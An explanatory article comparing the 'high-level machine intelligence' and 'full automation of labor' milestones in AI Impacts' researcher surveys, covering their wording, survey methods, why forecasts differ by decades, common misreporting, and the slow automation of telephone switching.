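# Human-level machine intelligence versus full automation of labor as AI milestones

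## What the two milestones say

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labor (FAOL) are two milestones in forecasts of artificial intelligence. Machines reach HLMI when they can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL when they can do the same for every occupation, such as truck driver or surgeon. Some writers spell out HLMI as "human-level machine intelligence", although machines that only equalled people at every task would not meet the definition.

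Both definitions come from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, that has asked published AI researchers for forecasts since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 researchers answered. Their combined forecasts gave an even chance of HLMI by 2047 and of FAOL by 2116. The two milestones sound alike but the forecasts are almost seventy years apart, so the exact wording is worth examining.

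Full automation in fact, where machines do the work of every occupation and nobody employs people to do it any more, is a third event that neither survey definition describes. Many readers have this event in mind when they see the words "full automation of labor".

### The wording

The 2023 questionnaire defines human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents are told to "ignore aspects of tasks for which being a human is intrinsically advantageous", such as being accepted as a juror, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

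The definition of full automation of labor (FAOL) has two steps. First, a single occupation counts as fully automatable once unaided machines can do it both better and at lower cost than people, with the same two instructions attached. FAOL is then the point "when all occupations are fully automatable". Grace and colleagues restate this as the point when "machines could be built to carry out the task" in every occupation, with better results and at lower cost than people achieve.

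Despite its name, full automation of labor (FAOL), as defined, requires only that jobs be automatable. Every driver, nurse and accountant could still be working in a world that had reached it, provided that someone could build the machines to replace them.

The HLMI definition is strict partly because it tightened an older one. For the 2016 survey, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, started from the definition in Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2016), which required a machine to manage "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They changed "most" to "every", replaced professions with tasks, and required machines to be better and cheaper rather than just as good as a typical person. Surveys that use the older definition should therefore produce earlier dates, other things being equal. The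 older definition was also about jobs, which the AI Impacts surveys cover in a separate question, FAOL. AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods describes the questions as almost entirely identical from year to year.

Several of the words need more explanation than the questionnaire gives.

The strictest reading of "unaided" rules out human help at any point, including a check of the finished work. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a looser standard. Under its rating rules, AI completes a piece of work independently even if a person briefly checks the output's quality, as a supervisor would check anyone's work, but not if a person has to revise the draft substantially. A job could pass that test with a person still checking the output, and the survey's respondents had to decide for themselves whether that makes the machine "aided."

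HLMI requires machines to do tasks better than human workers, but much of the evidence on what AI can do at work uses a lower bar. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 text-based tasks. They project that, if recent trends persist, leading language models will complete most such tasks with 88 to 97 percent success by 2030. Success here means "minimally sufficient quality". A report that an employer would barely accept may still be worse than one a good employee writes, so success at the top of that range would not meet the HLMI standard even for text tasks. The definition also leaves unclear whom the machine has to beat. Müller and Bostrom specified a typical human, but "human workers" could mean the average surgeon or the best one, and years of progress may lie between the two.

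Both milestones require machines to do the work better and **more cheaply** than human workers. A robot that cleans better than any human cleaner but at twice the price does not count, and neither does one that cleans equally well for a tenth of the price. Either milestone can therefore come closer without any gain in ability, if machines become cheaper or wages rise.

The HLMI definition covers "every task" and does not limit this to mental work. The survey also asked about 39 individual tasks, including folding laundry, assembling LEGO from instructions and installing the wiring in a house, so its designers counted physical work as tasks. AI Digest's survey on AI progress in 2025 reused the HLMI wording, and two accounts of it differ on whether physical work is included. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes HLMI as "seemingly including robotics", while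 AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes it as AI that beats people at "every cognitive task". The median forecast in AI Digest's survey was 2030, which is much bolder if HLMI includes physical work.

**The human-advantage exclusion.** For both milestones, respondents set aside any advantage that comes from being human and judge the machine on the rest of the work. For example, courts accept only people as jurors, so a machine could never count as better at being accepted as one. Without the exclusion, a few such cases would make both milestones impossible to reach, however capable machines became.

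**Feasibility.** Grace and colleagues defined each of the 39 individual tasks as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs could implement it in less than a year", whether or not the lab would choose to. They gave no equivalent definition for the two large milestones. It is natural to apply the same definition to them, but the fit is imperfect. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the HLMI question as being about the probability of HLMI "existing", whereas FAOL requires only that machines "could be built". If anything, this makes FAOL slightly easier to reach, by perhaps a year or so, which is small compared with a gap of decades.

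### Why HLMI seems to imply FAOL

The two definitions differ mainly in that one refers to "every task" and the other to "all occupations". If each occupation is itself a task, meeting the first definition logically entails meeting the second.

1. Suppose that every occupation counts as a task. Being a surgeon is then one large, complicated task.
2. Suppose that machines reach HLMI in some year. They can then do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
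3. Since every occupation is among the tasks, they can do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers.
4. That is FAOL. So FAOL arrives in the same year as HLMI or earlier, and cannot arrive later.

The same reasoning constrains probabilities. Every possible future that contains HLMI by a given year *y* also contains FAOL by that year, and there may be further futures that contain FAOL alone. Therefore

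P(FAOL by *y*) ≥ P(HLMI by *y*).

Someone who gives HLMI a 50 percent chance by 2047 has to give FAOL at least a 50 percent chance by then. The survey's combined forecasts break this rule by a wide margin, but no individual respondent was inconsistent, because different people answered the two questions.

The inequality needs the same background assumptions on both sides, and the questionnaire did not quite supply them. Only the HLMI question came with the instruction to assume that human scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption". Call that condition *N*. What follows from the logic is then the weaker statement

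P(FAOL by *y*) ≥ P(HLMI by *y*, given *N*) × P(*N*).

Suppose a respondent sees a 50 percent chance of HLMI by 2047 if science continues without major disruption, and an 80 percent chance that it will. The minimum probability they can consistently give FAOL by 2047 then falls from 50 percent to 40 percent. It would be much lower only if they thought a major disruption was likely.

### Is an occupation a task?

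The whole argument depends on its first step, which Grace and colleagues present only as plausible. They suggest that people might think of an occupation as a complex task, as composed of tasks, or as closely connected with one of these, so that HLMI would either imply FAOL or suggest that it was close. In the earlier preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) were more guarded and called the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable".

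The proof works if an occupation is itself a task, but it has a gap if an occupation is only composed of tasks, because being able to do each part does not guarantee being able to do the whole. A cook who can make every dish on the menu may still be unable to run the kitchen on a busy night. A list of a job's tasks seems to leave out at least two parts of the job: fitting the tasks together and taking responsibility for the result.

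The first of these is a weak objection to the proof. A task, in the ordinary sense, is a piece of work with an outcome that someone can judge. Fitting tasks together meets that definition, so "every task" includes coordination such as running the kitchen for an evening. A forecaster who expects HLMI but believes that machines will still be unable to coordinate a job has left coordination out of "every task", perhaps without noticing.

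Accountability for the result is harder to classify. Part of it is skill, such as catching and correcting one's own errors, and that part is a task like any other. Another part is being someone an employer can dismiss, a patient can sue or a licensing board can strike off, and a machine does not acquire that standing by becoming more capable. If this standing counts as an intrinsic advantage of being human, both definitions exclude it and the proof still holds. But if an occupation with no one accountable is no longer the same occupation, machines might do every task and FAOL would still not have arrived. The questionnaire does not specify which interpretation applies.

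Read literally, the text supports the proof. "Every task" sets no limit on size, and in the definition of FAOL, "carry out the task" refers to doing the whole occupation. But "task" also has a narrower everyday use. In O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations and the source of the tasks that Mertens and colleagues tested, tasks are entries listed under an occupation. A respondent who understood the word this way would think of something short and well specified, and would not count being a surgeon as a task. On this narrow reading, the proof's first step is false and the order of the two milestones is open. AI Impacts tests its questions by having people take the survey while thinking aloud, and from that experience Grace and colleagues suggest other ways respondents may interpret the two questions differently. They may include physical manipulation when they think about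 occupations but omit it when they think about tasks, or they may take FAOL to require adoption despite the instruction.

Machines could also reach FAOL without HLMI, because some tasks are not part of any job. One of the survey's 39 tasks was to beat novices at half of a set of Atari video games after twenty minutes of play. No firm hires people for their skill at a game they have just learned, so machines could take over every occupation without that ability. FAOL could still come first if "better than human workers" limited "every task" to tasks that workers do, because a machine can be better at a job as a whole while being worse at one part of it. An automated bookkeeper that never makes an arithmetical mistake might explain the accounts less clearly than a person, and a client could still reasonably prefer it overall. Bookkeeping would then count as automatable under FAOL, but HLMI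 would also require machines to explain the accounts more clearly than people do.

Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the question about full automation of labor (FAOL) was "logically similar" to the one about human-level machine intelligence (HLMI). A stronger claim would be hard to defend, because the relation between the two events depends on whether occupations count as tasks. If they do, HLMI is the more demanding event. Otherwise, neither event implies the other.

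### Automatable, automated, or simply gone

Neither milestone implies that all jobs will actually be automated. Once a machine can do a job better and more cheaply, an employer still has to hear of it, pay for it and rearrange the work around it, and in some trades a regulator has to permit it. The definitions set no limit on this delay, called the adoption lag, and for some jobs it might never end. For example, courts might keep using human jurors even if a machine could weigh evidence better than any jury.

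The two kinds of claim are easily confused. *The Future of Employment*, a widely known Oxford study of occupations and their "probability of computerisation", estimates that about 47 percent of total US employment is "at risk". This figure describes the exposure of jobs to technology. A reader who repeats it as a forecast that 47 percent of jobs will disappear is assuming, without evidence, what employers will decide and when.

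Jobs can also disappear while both milestones are far off. An employer may replace people with a machine that does the work worse, if it is cheap enough to make up for the loss of quality. The occupation still doesn't count as fully automatable, because the machine is not better than the people it replaced. If this happened in every occupation, all labor would actually be automated before FAOL was reached. That is very unlikely across all occupations, because some customers will pay for quality, but it is quite ordinary in a single occupation.

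A change in the product can have the same effect without a machine. When a café switches to paper plates, the person who washes the dishes loses their job. Strictly, this is not automation, because the work has stopped and no machine has taken it over. The number of people employed to wash dishes would fall either way, so a fall in employment doesn't necessarily show what machines can do.

The definition of FAOL leaves open whether "all occupations" includes future ones. Just before the FAOL question, respondents had to think of an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. The word "existing" points to today's jobs, but it does not appear in the definition, so a respondent could fairly include jobs that nobody has thought of yet. With an open list of occupations, unlike a fixed one, each new line of work in which people do better than machines postpones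 FAOL and could even undo it after it had arrived.

Suppose that by 2060 machines can do every job that existed in 2023, but a new profession has emerged, settling disputes between automated firms, and machines are still poor at it. FAOL has been reached if "all occupations" means those that existed in 2023, but not if it includes new ones. The proof that HLMI implies FAOL therefore holds only if "every task" includes new tasks whenever "all occupations" includes new occupations. A forecaster who considers today's tasks but tomorrow's jobs can consistently predict that HLMI will come first. New occupations do count towards whether labor is actually fully automated, since the people in them are still working.

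### A hotel receptionist

The differences are easier to see in a simplified job, such as that of a hotel receptionist with four tasks: answering booking enquiries, checking guests in and taking payment, carrying bags up for guests who need help, and dealing with trouble, such as a double-booked room or a fire alarm. One job cannot show that HLMI or FAOL has been reached, because both are claims about all work. But if the job does not meet a milestone's conditions, that milestone has not been reached, so the job can be used to test each one.

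*Software handles enquiries and check-in better and more cheaply than the receptionist, but no machine can carry the bags or placate unhappy guests.* HLMI has not arrived, because machines cannot do two of the tasks, and neither has FAOL, because they cannot do the whole job. The hotel still employs a receptionist, so the job has not actually been fully automated either. The receptionist may even be more in demand than before, because if online booking fills more rooms, there will be more bags to carry and more guests to placate. The economist Growiec argues in *Automation, Partial and Full* that when machines take over some steps of a complex task, demand for human work in the remaining complementary steps rises, and that it falls only when the whole task is automated.

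*Four separate machines now do the four tasks, each better and more cheaply than a person, but none of them can run the desk.* None can put a fire alarm ahead of the queue or account for missing cash at the end of the shift. Whether the receptionist's job still blocks HLMI depends on what counts as a task. If a forecaster counts only the four listed items, the job no longer blocks HLMI but still blocks FAOL. If the forecaster also counts running the desk for a night, it blocks both. Nor has the job been fully automated in practice. The hotel still has to pay someone to stand at the desk for the whole shift, so the four machines save it less than their individual prices suggest.

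Suppose a single system can run a hotel's front desk all night, better than the receptionist and for less money, but the hotel keeps the receptionist. The owner may not have refitted the lobby yet, or the guests may like to see a face. The job no longer blocks HLMI or FAOL, but it still keeps labor from being fully automated in practice. If every occupation were in this condition, FAOL could have arrived without anyone losing a job.

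A budget hotel might close its front desk and install a check-in kiosk that is slower than the receptionist and useless in an emergency. The kiosk is far cheaper, and guests accept the worse service for a lower room rate. If every hotel did this, the receptionist's occupation would be automated in practice for the work hotels still offered. It would not be fully automatable in the survey's sense, because the machine is cheaper but not better, so full automation of labor (FAOL) would not have been reached. Human-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would not have been reached either, because of the tasks the kiosk does badly. Guests now carry their own bags, so that part of the job disappeared because the hotel changed what it sells, without a machine taking it over.

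### What each event includes

The table follows the literal wording wherever readers have disagreed about it.

| | HLMI | FAOL | Full automation in fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical work | Included, although some summaries restrict HLMI to cognitive tasks | Included | Included |
| Jobs reserved to people by law | The work counts; the legal bar does not | The work counts; the legal bar does not | The bar counts: the event cannot happen while the law keeps people in the job |
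| Jobs where customers want a person | The work counts; any intrinsic advantage of being human does not | The work counts; any intrinsic advantage of being human does not | The preference counts for as long as customers pay for it |
| Cost | Machines must be cheaper as well as better | Machines must be cheaper as well as better | No set test; employers may choose a machine that is cheaper and worse |
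| Fitting a job's tasks together | Included only if this is itself a task, which is disputed | Included | Included where the job still requires it |
| Tasks that are nobody's job | Included | Left out | Left out |
| Actual use of the machines | Not required | Not required | Required |

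## Surveys of AI researchers from 2016 to 2023

In each of its surveys, AI Impacts randomly assigned some respondents to the HLMI question and others to the FAOL question, so the surveys also tested how wording affects forecasts. Chance differences between the two groups could shift the answers somewhat, but they are very unlikely to explain gaps of sixty years or more in the same direction in three consecutive surveys. The gaps must come from differences between the two sets of questions or in how people read them.

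### Who answered and what they forecast

For the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine-learning conferences the year before, and 352 (21 percent) replied. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the authors at the same two conferences, and 738 (17 percent) replied. In 2023 they wrote to every author they could reach from six conferences and journals. Of the 20,066 email addresses they found, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people (15 percent) replied. Participants could claim $50, and the invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress.

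With response rates this low, the people who replied may differ from those who didn't. Grace and colleagues checked this in 2023 by looking up public information on samples of both groups. Women made up about two thirds as large a share of respondents as of non-respondents, and the same was true of researchers in industry. Researchers in Asia were also a little less likely to reply, and respondents who had studied there as undergraduates expected HLMI about 11 years sooner than the rest. A skewed sample could therefore make the forecasts for both milestones earlier or later than those of the whole field. It could not easily create the gap between them, because people were randomly assigned a milestone after they had opened the survey.

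The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts reached a 10 percent and a 50 percent chance.

| Survey | People asked about HLMI | People asked about FAOL | HLMI, 10% | HLMI, 50% | FAOL, 10% | FAOL, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 259 | 97 | 2025 | 2061 | 2036 | 2136 or 2138 |
| 2022 | 461 | 202 | 2029 | 2060 | 2050 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | 774 | 2027 | 2047 | 2037 | 2116 |

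The 2016 survey's date for FAOL appears as both 2138 and 2136 because of rounding. In their 2017 paper, Grace and colleagues put the 50 percent point 122 years ahead, in 2138, but rounded this to 120 years in the abstract, which gives 2136. Their 2025 article uses 2138 in an appendix and 2136 in the main text.

The forecast date for FAOL has been much less stable than the date for HLMI. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved by one year, while the FAOL date moved back by more than 25 years. Over the next fourteen months, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier. The wider pool of conferences in 2023 does not explain these shifts. Grace and colleagues compared researchers from the two original conferences with the rest and found that their HLMI dates differed by less than a year and their FAOL dates by about six years.

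These dates are all past opinions, the most recent from October 2023. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports a further round from 2024, and its title describes the results as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The three older rounds are still useful for studying how much wording affects the answers, since the questions hardly changed between them.

### From three answers to one date

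Each respondent forecast HLMI or FAOL by giving three pairs of a year and a probability. Half of them were given probabilities of 10, 50 and 90 percent and estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to become that likely. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI, the longest period was 40 years instead of 50 because of a mistake in an early survey, which the team kept so that later rounds would be comparable.

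Grace and colleagues turned these answers into a date in three steps.

1. They fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points. The curve shows the probability, according to that person, that the milestone has arrived by each future year. They used the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero and climb towards 100 percent. One number sets the curve's shape and another sets how far it stretches in time.
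2. They averaged the curves. If *Fᵢ(t)* is the probability that respondent *i* gives to arrival within *t* years, the combined forecast from *n* respondents is *F(t)* = (*F₁(t)* + … + *Fₙ(t)*) ÷ *n*.
3. They read off the year in which the average reaches 50 percent.

A date produced by averaging respondents' probabilities may not match any respondent's own estimate. If one respondent gives full automation of labor a 90 percent chance by 2100 and another gives it a 10 percent chance, the average is 50 percent.

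The fitting step loses some information because a curve with two adjustable numbers usually cannot pass through three points. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the worst-fitting curves matched two of a person's points but not the third. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98 percent. Such poor fits were a minority, and the combined forecasts barely changed when Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched every point exactly.

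A bigger problem is how far the forecasts extrapolate. In the 2023 survey, the 50 percent date for full automation of labor was 2116, 93 years away, but half of the respondents had given no probability for anything beyond 50 years. Their contribution to the 2116 forecast came entirely from the curve fitted to their answers about earlier dates.

An exponential curve, which is the simplest member of the gamma family, shows how much this can matter. It assumes the same chance of arrival in every year, provided that the milestone has not arrived already. If a respondent gives probability *p* to arrival within 50 years, the curve reaches 50 percent after

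*T* = 50 × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 ÷ (1 − *p*)) years.

An answer of 20 percent gives *T* = 155 years, and an answer of 30 percent gives 97 years. Few people could defend a difference of ten percentage points on a question like this, but it moves the date by 58 years. The average answer in 2023 was just under 25 percent.

The 50 percent date also depends on the shape of the curve. If the yearly chance starts at zero and rises, as in a gamma curve with shape parameter 2, the same answer of 20 percent within 50 years implies a 50 percent date 102 years away instead of 155. A respondent's answers for 10 and 20 years help to choose between shapes, but for FAOL most of those answers were at or near zero, so they provide little information about the shape.

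### The gap in the raw answers

The gap also appears in the median answers from 2023, which Adamczewski tabulated before any fitting or averaging. It is therefore not a product of the method, even though the late dates depend heavily on the fitted curves.

| Question | HLMI | FAOL |
|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10 percent chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50 percent chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90 percent chance | 50 | 100 |
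| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years (HLMI) or 50 years (FAOL) | 50% | 10% |

Respondents gave much later dates for FAOL than for HLMI, however the question was asked. The median chance they gave FAOL was a fifth of the median chance they gave HLMI, even with ten more years allowed for FAOL. The gap is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain. It is 69 years in the published forecast and 50 years between the median answers for when each milestone would have a 50% chance.

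The published date for a 10 percent chance of FAOL is 2037, 14 years after the survey, but in the raw answers, the median respondent who named a year for that chance put it 40 years away. The published date comes from averaging respondents' probability curves, which gives a lot of weight to a confident minority. If one person in ten is sure that FAOL will arrive by 2037 and the other nine rule that out, the average is a 10 percent chance by 2037.

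Opinion on FAOL was sharply divided. For 2040 and 2060, Adamczewski found that a large majority of respondents gave very low probabilities and a few gave high ones. For 2080 and 2100, the answers formed two clusters, one near zero and one near 100 percent. The clusters roughly balance at the published date of 2116, and few respondents may actually have thought the chances were even at that point. The sceptical cluster also keeps the average so low that, by the original method, the combined forecast for FAOL does not reach 80 percent until 2843. The HLMI answers also varied widely but did not form two clusters.

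Few of the sceptics thought FAOL impossible. Respondents asked for years could answer "never", which Grace and colleagues coded as 100 million years. In Adamczewski's table, the mean wait for a 50 percent chance of FAOL is about 784,000 years, and it would take less than 1 percent of respondents answering "never" to produce that mean. Respondents asked for probabilities could not answer "never", so it is harder to tell whether they thought FAOL impossible.

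### One forecast from two questions

Adamczewski proposed treating the HLMI and FAOL questions as two versions of the same question. He pooled the answers, giving each version equal weight, and took the median of the individual curves at each year instead of the mean. This gave a single forecast for the automation of "all tasks or occupations", with a 20 percent chance by 2048, 50 percent by 2073 and 80 percent by 2103.

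His main reason for pooling is that most readers will remember only one number, and if they are given two they can pick the one that suits them. He also points out that earlier analyses already combined answers from people who supplied years with answers from people who supplied probabilities, even though that difference in wording also affects the results. In 2023, the predicted wait for HLMI was 17 years among those who supplied years and 34 among those who supplied probabilities.

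Pooling makes sense only if respondents took the two questions to be about the same event. Otherwise, 2073 is not a forecast of either event. Adamczewski was only moderately confident that pooling was an improvement.

He had very low confidence in the switch from the mean to the median, and the split over FAOL shows why the choice is difficult. If six of eleven people give FAOL a 5 percent chance by 2100 and the other five give it 95 percent, the mean is 46 percent and the median is 5 percent. If one of the six switches to 95 percent, the mean rises only to 54 percent, but the median jumps to 95 percent. A median curve can therefore climb steeply while opinion is evenly divided, making the group look surer of the timing than it is. Showing the range of individual views alongside the curve, as Adamczewski recommends, helps correct this impression. For 2048, the middle half of the pooled answers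 ranged from a 1 to a 60 percent chance.

### Possible explanations

Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what causes the gap. They and others have suggested several explanations, and the published answers allow a rough test of each.

The forecasts for single occupations are the most helpful evidence about the gap between HLMI and FAOL. Before reaching the FAOL question, respondents estimated when four jobs would become fully automatable: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. In 2023 the combined forecasts put both surgeon and AI researcher later than HLMI. In 2016 respondents put HLMI 45 years away and AI researcher between 80 and 124 years away, depending on where they had studied. The gap therefore appears even for a single familiar job that the respondents do themselves, so it does not depend on the word "all" in "all occupations" or on some obscure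 job that nobody can automate. Respondents expected truck driving to become automatable in about twelve years, so a good explanation has to account for why they expected a delay of decades for AI researchers but not for truck drivers.

Respondents to the FAOL question may have forecast when machines would actually replace people, despite being told to think about feasibility. The phrase "full automation of labor" encourages this reading, and Grace and colleagues wrote in 2017 that the question "emphasized consequences for employment".

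The forecasts for individual occupations are evidence against reading FAOL as adoption being the main cause. In 2016 respondents expected truck driving to be automatable by 2027 and retail sales by 2031. If these were forecasts of adoption, respondents were predicting that hardly anyone would drive a truck for a living within eleven years, which is a much bolder claim than most of them can have intended. For those jobs, they seem to have followed the instruction to consider feasibility rather than adoption. They might have stopped following it when they reached the question about "full automation of labor", but they had already given a late date for automating the job of AI researcher. Some people probably did read FAOL as adoption, and a mixture of readings would help to explain why the answers split into two clusters, but it can't account for the whole pattern.

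Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science would continue undisrupted, so a respondent who expected a war or a collapse in research funding could give a later date for FAOL without contradicting themselves.

The inequality P(FAOL by *y*) ≥ P(HLMI by *y*, given *N*) × P(*N*), where *N* is undisrupted science, gives the minimum chance of disruption that respondents would have had to assume for the condition to explain the difference. In the raw answers that Adamczewski tabulated, the mean chance within ten years was 18.3 percent for HLMI and 6.0 percent for FAOL. Respondents would therefore have had to put the chance of undisrupted science over those ten years at no more than 6.0 ÷ 18.3, or 33 percent, making a major disruption at least twice as likely as not.

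The twenty-year figures, 34.7 percent and 12.3 percent, weaken the explanation further. They put the upper limit on the chance of avoiding a disruption at 35 percent, almost the same as the ten-year figures do. That chance should be noticeably lower over twenty years, because a disruption has more time to happen. The calculation is only approximate, since the figures are averages over different people, but the condition could explain at most a modest part of the gap.

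If people counted physical work as part of jobs but not of tasks, they would expect FAOL, but not HLMI, to require advances in robotics.

However, respondents do not seem to have regarded physical work as the hard part. In the Grace and colleagues preprint, only six of the 39 individual tasks have a 50 percent date more than ten years away. Five of those are intellectual, such as replicating a machine-learning paper or proving publishable theorems, and the sixth is wiring a house, at 17 years. Folding laundry and assembling LEGO both come sooner. When asked to name an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable, respondents most often chose one in computing and mathematics (91 answers) or the sciences (77), followed by healthcare practitioners (56), management (49), and arts, design, entertainment, sports and media (39). Apart from parts of healthcare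 and science, these fields mostly do not involve manual work. The difficulty of robotics also cannot explain why respondents expected the job of AI researcher to be automated only after HLMI was reached.

Just before the FAOL question, respondents chose a job that would be very hard to automate and estimated when it would be automated. That gave them a late date as a natural starting point for their FAOL answer.

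The changes between surveys also suggest that people answered the FAOL question by thinking about the hardest jobs. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 respondents' estimates of when each milestone would have a 50 percent chance of being reached, leaving out the most extreme answers. The date for FAOL came 38 years closer, the date for the occupation each respondent chose as the last to be automated came 32 years closer, and the date for AI researchers came 22 years closer. The date for surgeons moved by only six years, the date for retail salespeople by three, and the date for truck drivers hardly at all. The margins of error are wide, from 13 to 62 years for FAOL.

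HLMI respondents had no similar prompt to search for the hardest task. In the 2016 questionnaire, the HLMI question came near the beginning, before the questions about individual tasks. Many people probably thought of typical tasks and gave a date that suited those. There is some evidence of this in the 2023 results, where the combined forecast was 24 years away for HLMI but 27 years away for solving a long-standing problem in mathematics. Solving such a problem is a task, so machines that can do every task better than people should not arrive first, at least if the problem is one that people could solve. If this explanation is right, respondents considered their FAOL answers more carefully, and the HLMI dates are too early given the respondents' own views about individual tasks.

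The different forecasts for an AI researcher's job and tasks suggest that respondents thought of tasks as short and well specified. One of the 39 tasks was to take a research question stated in a single sentence, run a study on it and write a paper that a leading conference could accept, all without human help. Respondents expected AI to do this in 19 years, five years before HLMI, but expected the job itself to be automated after HLMI. Researchers may see choosing the question, noticing when a line of work is failing and deciding what to try next as most of their job, but not as one of its tasks.

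Part of the difference comes from the standard machines had to meet. The paper only had to be acceptable, whereas the job counted as automatable only if machines did it better and more cheaply than human researchers. But HLMI set the same high standard and was still predicted to arrive before the job was automated. A narrow meaning of "task" explains that order more directly than the other explanations do. It also does not affect truck driving, because driving a truck is already close to a single task.

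**Unsettled beliefs.** Perhaps most respondents had no firm view of either milestone and made up an answer on the spot. Only 7.6 percent reported having thought "a great deal" about when something like HLMI would be developed. The team discarded answers from 206 people who gave lower probabilities for later dates, even though the chance that a milestone has already been reached cannot fall over time. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia put the automation of every job 104 years away and the automation of one of those jobs, AI researcher, 109 years away. The fitted curves may have produced some of that difference, but the two forecasts are hard to reconcile.

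Another question in the 2023 survey points to a smaller gap between HLMI and FAOL. It asked respondents to suppose that HLMI had arrived and to estimate how likely AI was to be vastly better than humans at all professions within the next thirty years. The median answer was 60 percent. If AI is vastly better than people at every profession, and cheap enough, FAOL has been reached. The median respondent therefore thought that FAOL would probably follow HLMI within thirty years, while the separate forecasts put almost seventy years between them. However, Grace and colleagues describe this question as being about professions in their text and about tasks in a chart caption.

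Unsettled beliefs explain why the wording could matter so much, but not why respondents predicted FAOL later than HLMI in all three surveys. If they were guessing at random, they should have put FAOL first about as often as HLMI. Most likely, the word "task" made respondents think of small, well-defined pieces of work, the questions about occupations made them think of the hardest jobs, and few had views settled enough to keep the wording from affecting their answers.

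### An experiment that would decide

The HLMI and FAOL questions differ in several ways, so the published results cannot fully separate the causes of the gap between their answers. A new survey could vary these differences independently. The existing surveys already assign questions at random, and the 2023 survey collected 2,488 usable sets of answers to the two questions. A sample of that size could be split among eight versions of the questionnaire, with about 310 people each, to test every combination of three changes. A second round could test the remaining differences.

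| Change to the questionnaire | Explanation supported if the gap shrinks |
|---|---|
| State in the HLMI question that doing a whole occupation counts as a task | A narrow meaning of "task" |
| Ask about FAOL without the earlier questions on occupations, and about HLMI with them | The questions that came before |
| Attach the condition about undisrupted science to both questions | Expected disruption |
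| State in both questions that physical work counts | Physical work |
| Ask for two FAOL dates, one for when machines could do every job and one for when they do | Reading adoption into FAOL |

If a broader definition of "task" moves the HLMI forecast towards 2116, respondents had been leaving out the hard parts of jobs. If removing the questions on occupations moves the FAOL forecast towards 2047, those questions had been leading respondents to give later dates.

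It would also help to ask some respondents both questions, in random order, and have anyone who gives two different dates explain the difference. Respondents who believe that machines will be able to do every task long before they can do a whole job should keep the dates apart and be able to say why, while those without a settled view are more likely to notice the conflict and bring the dates together. Seeing both questions might itself prompt people to be consistent, so other groups would still need to see only one.

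### How the results get misreported

The most common mistake is to report the HLMI date alone. Adamczewski looked at the first twenty works that Google Scholar listed as citing the 2023 survey. Of the seven that gave a date for either milestone, six gave only HLMI and one gave both. This is a small sample, but a VentureBeat headline similarly mentioned only a 50 percent chance that AI beats humans at all tasks in 20 years. The different answer to a question about occupations appeared only in the article itself.

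The article also described FAOL as the point when "an occupation" becomes fully automatable, but the definition covers every occupation. The same respondents expected one occupation, truck driving, to become automatable about eighty years before FAOL.

None of the surveys asked when machines will have taken over all jobs, so treating FAOL as a forecast of that is another mistake. The survey team encouraged it in the abstract of the 2017 paper, where Grace and colleagues wrote that researchers saw a 50 percent chance "of automating all human jobs in 120 years". A reader who sees only the abstract will reasonably take this to mean a world without human workers.

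In the published graphs, the narrow band around the combined forecast shows only how precisely the survey measured the average, but it is easy to misread as the range of expert opinion. The band gets thinner as more people respond, even if they disagree just as much. Adamczewski notes that a band wide enough to hold 95 percent of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole graph.

An accurate summary of the 2023 results needs both dates, the word "could" and the year of the survey.

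## Telephone operators and the decades between invention and use

The surveys asked when machines could do people's work, not how long employers would then take to use them. Telephone switching is a completed case of automation that can help estimate that delay. In the early telephone network, a human operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. In the United States, machines did not fully take over this task for local calls until almost ninety years after the invention of the first automatic switch. For much of that period the machines were no better or cheaper than the operators, so only part of it was an adoption lag.

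Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, trace the history through the archives of AT&T, which ran most of the US network. Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented the first mechanical switch in 1889, allegedly because the local operator was married to a competitor and redirecting his calls. In later versions, the caller turned a dial that sent electrical pulses to the telephone exchange, where they moved a series of selectors to complete the circuit. A few independent companies bought Strowger's system, but AT&T waited thirty years.

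| Date | Event | Years since invention |
|---|---|---|
| March 1889 | Strowger invents the mechanical switch | 0 |
| 1917 | AT&T's engineers recommend automatic switching for large cities | 28 |
| November 1919 | AT&T installs its first dial telephones, in Norfolk, Virginia | 30 |
| 1930 | 32 percent of AT&T's telephones use dials | 41 |
| 1940 | 60 percent use dials | 51 |
| June 1978 | AT&T converts its last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island, California | 89 |

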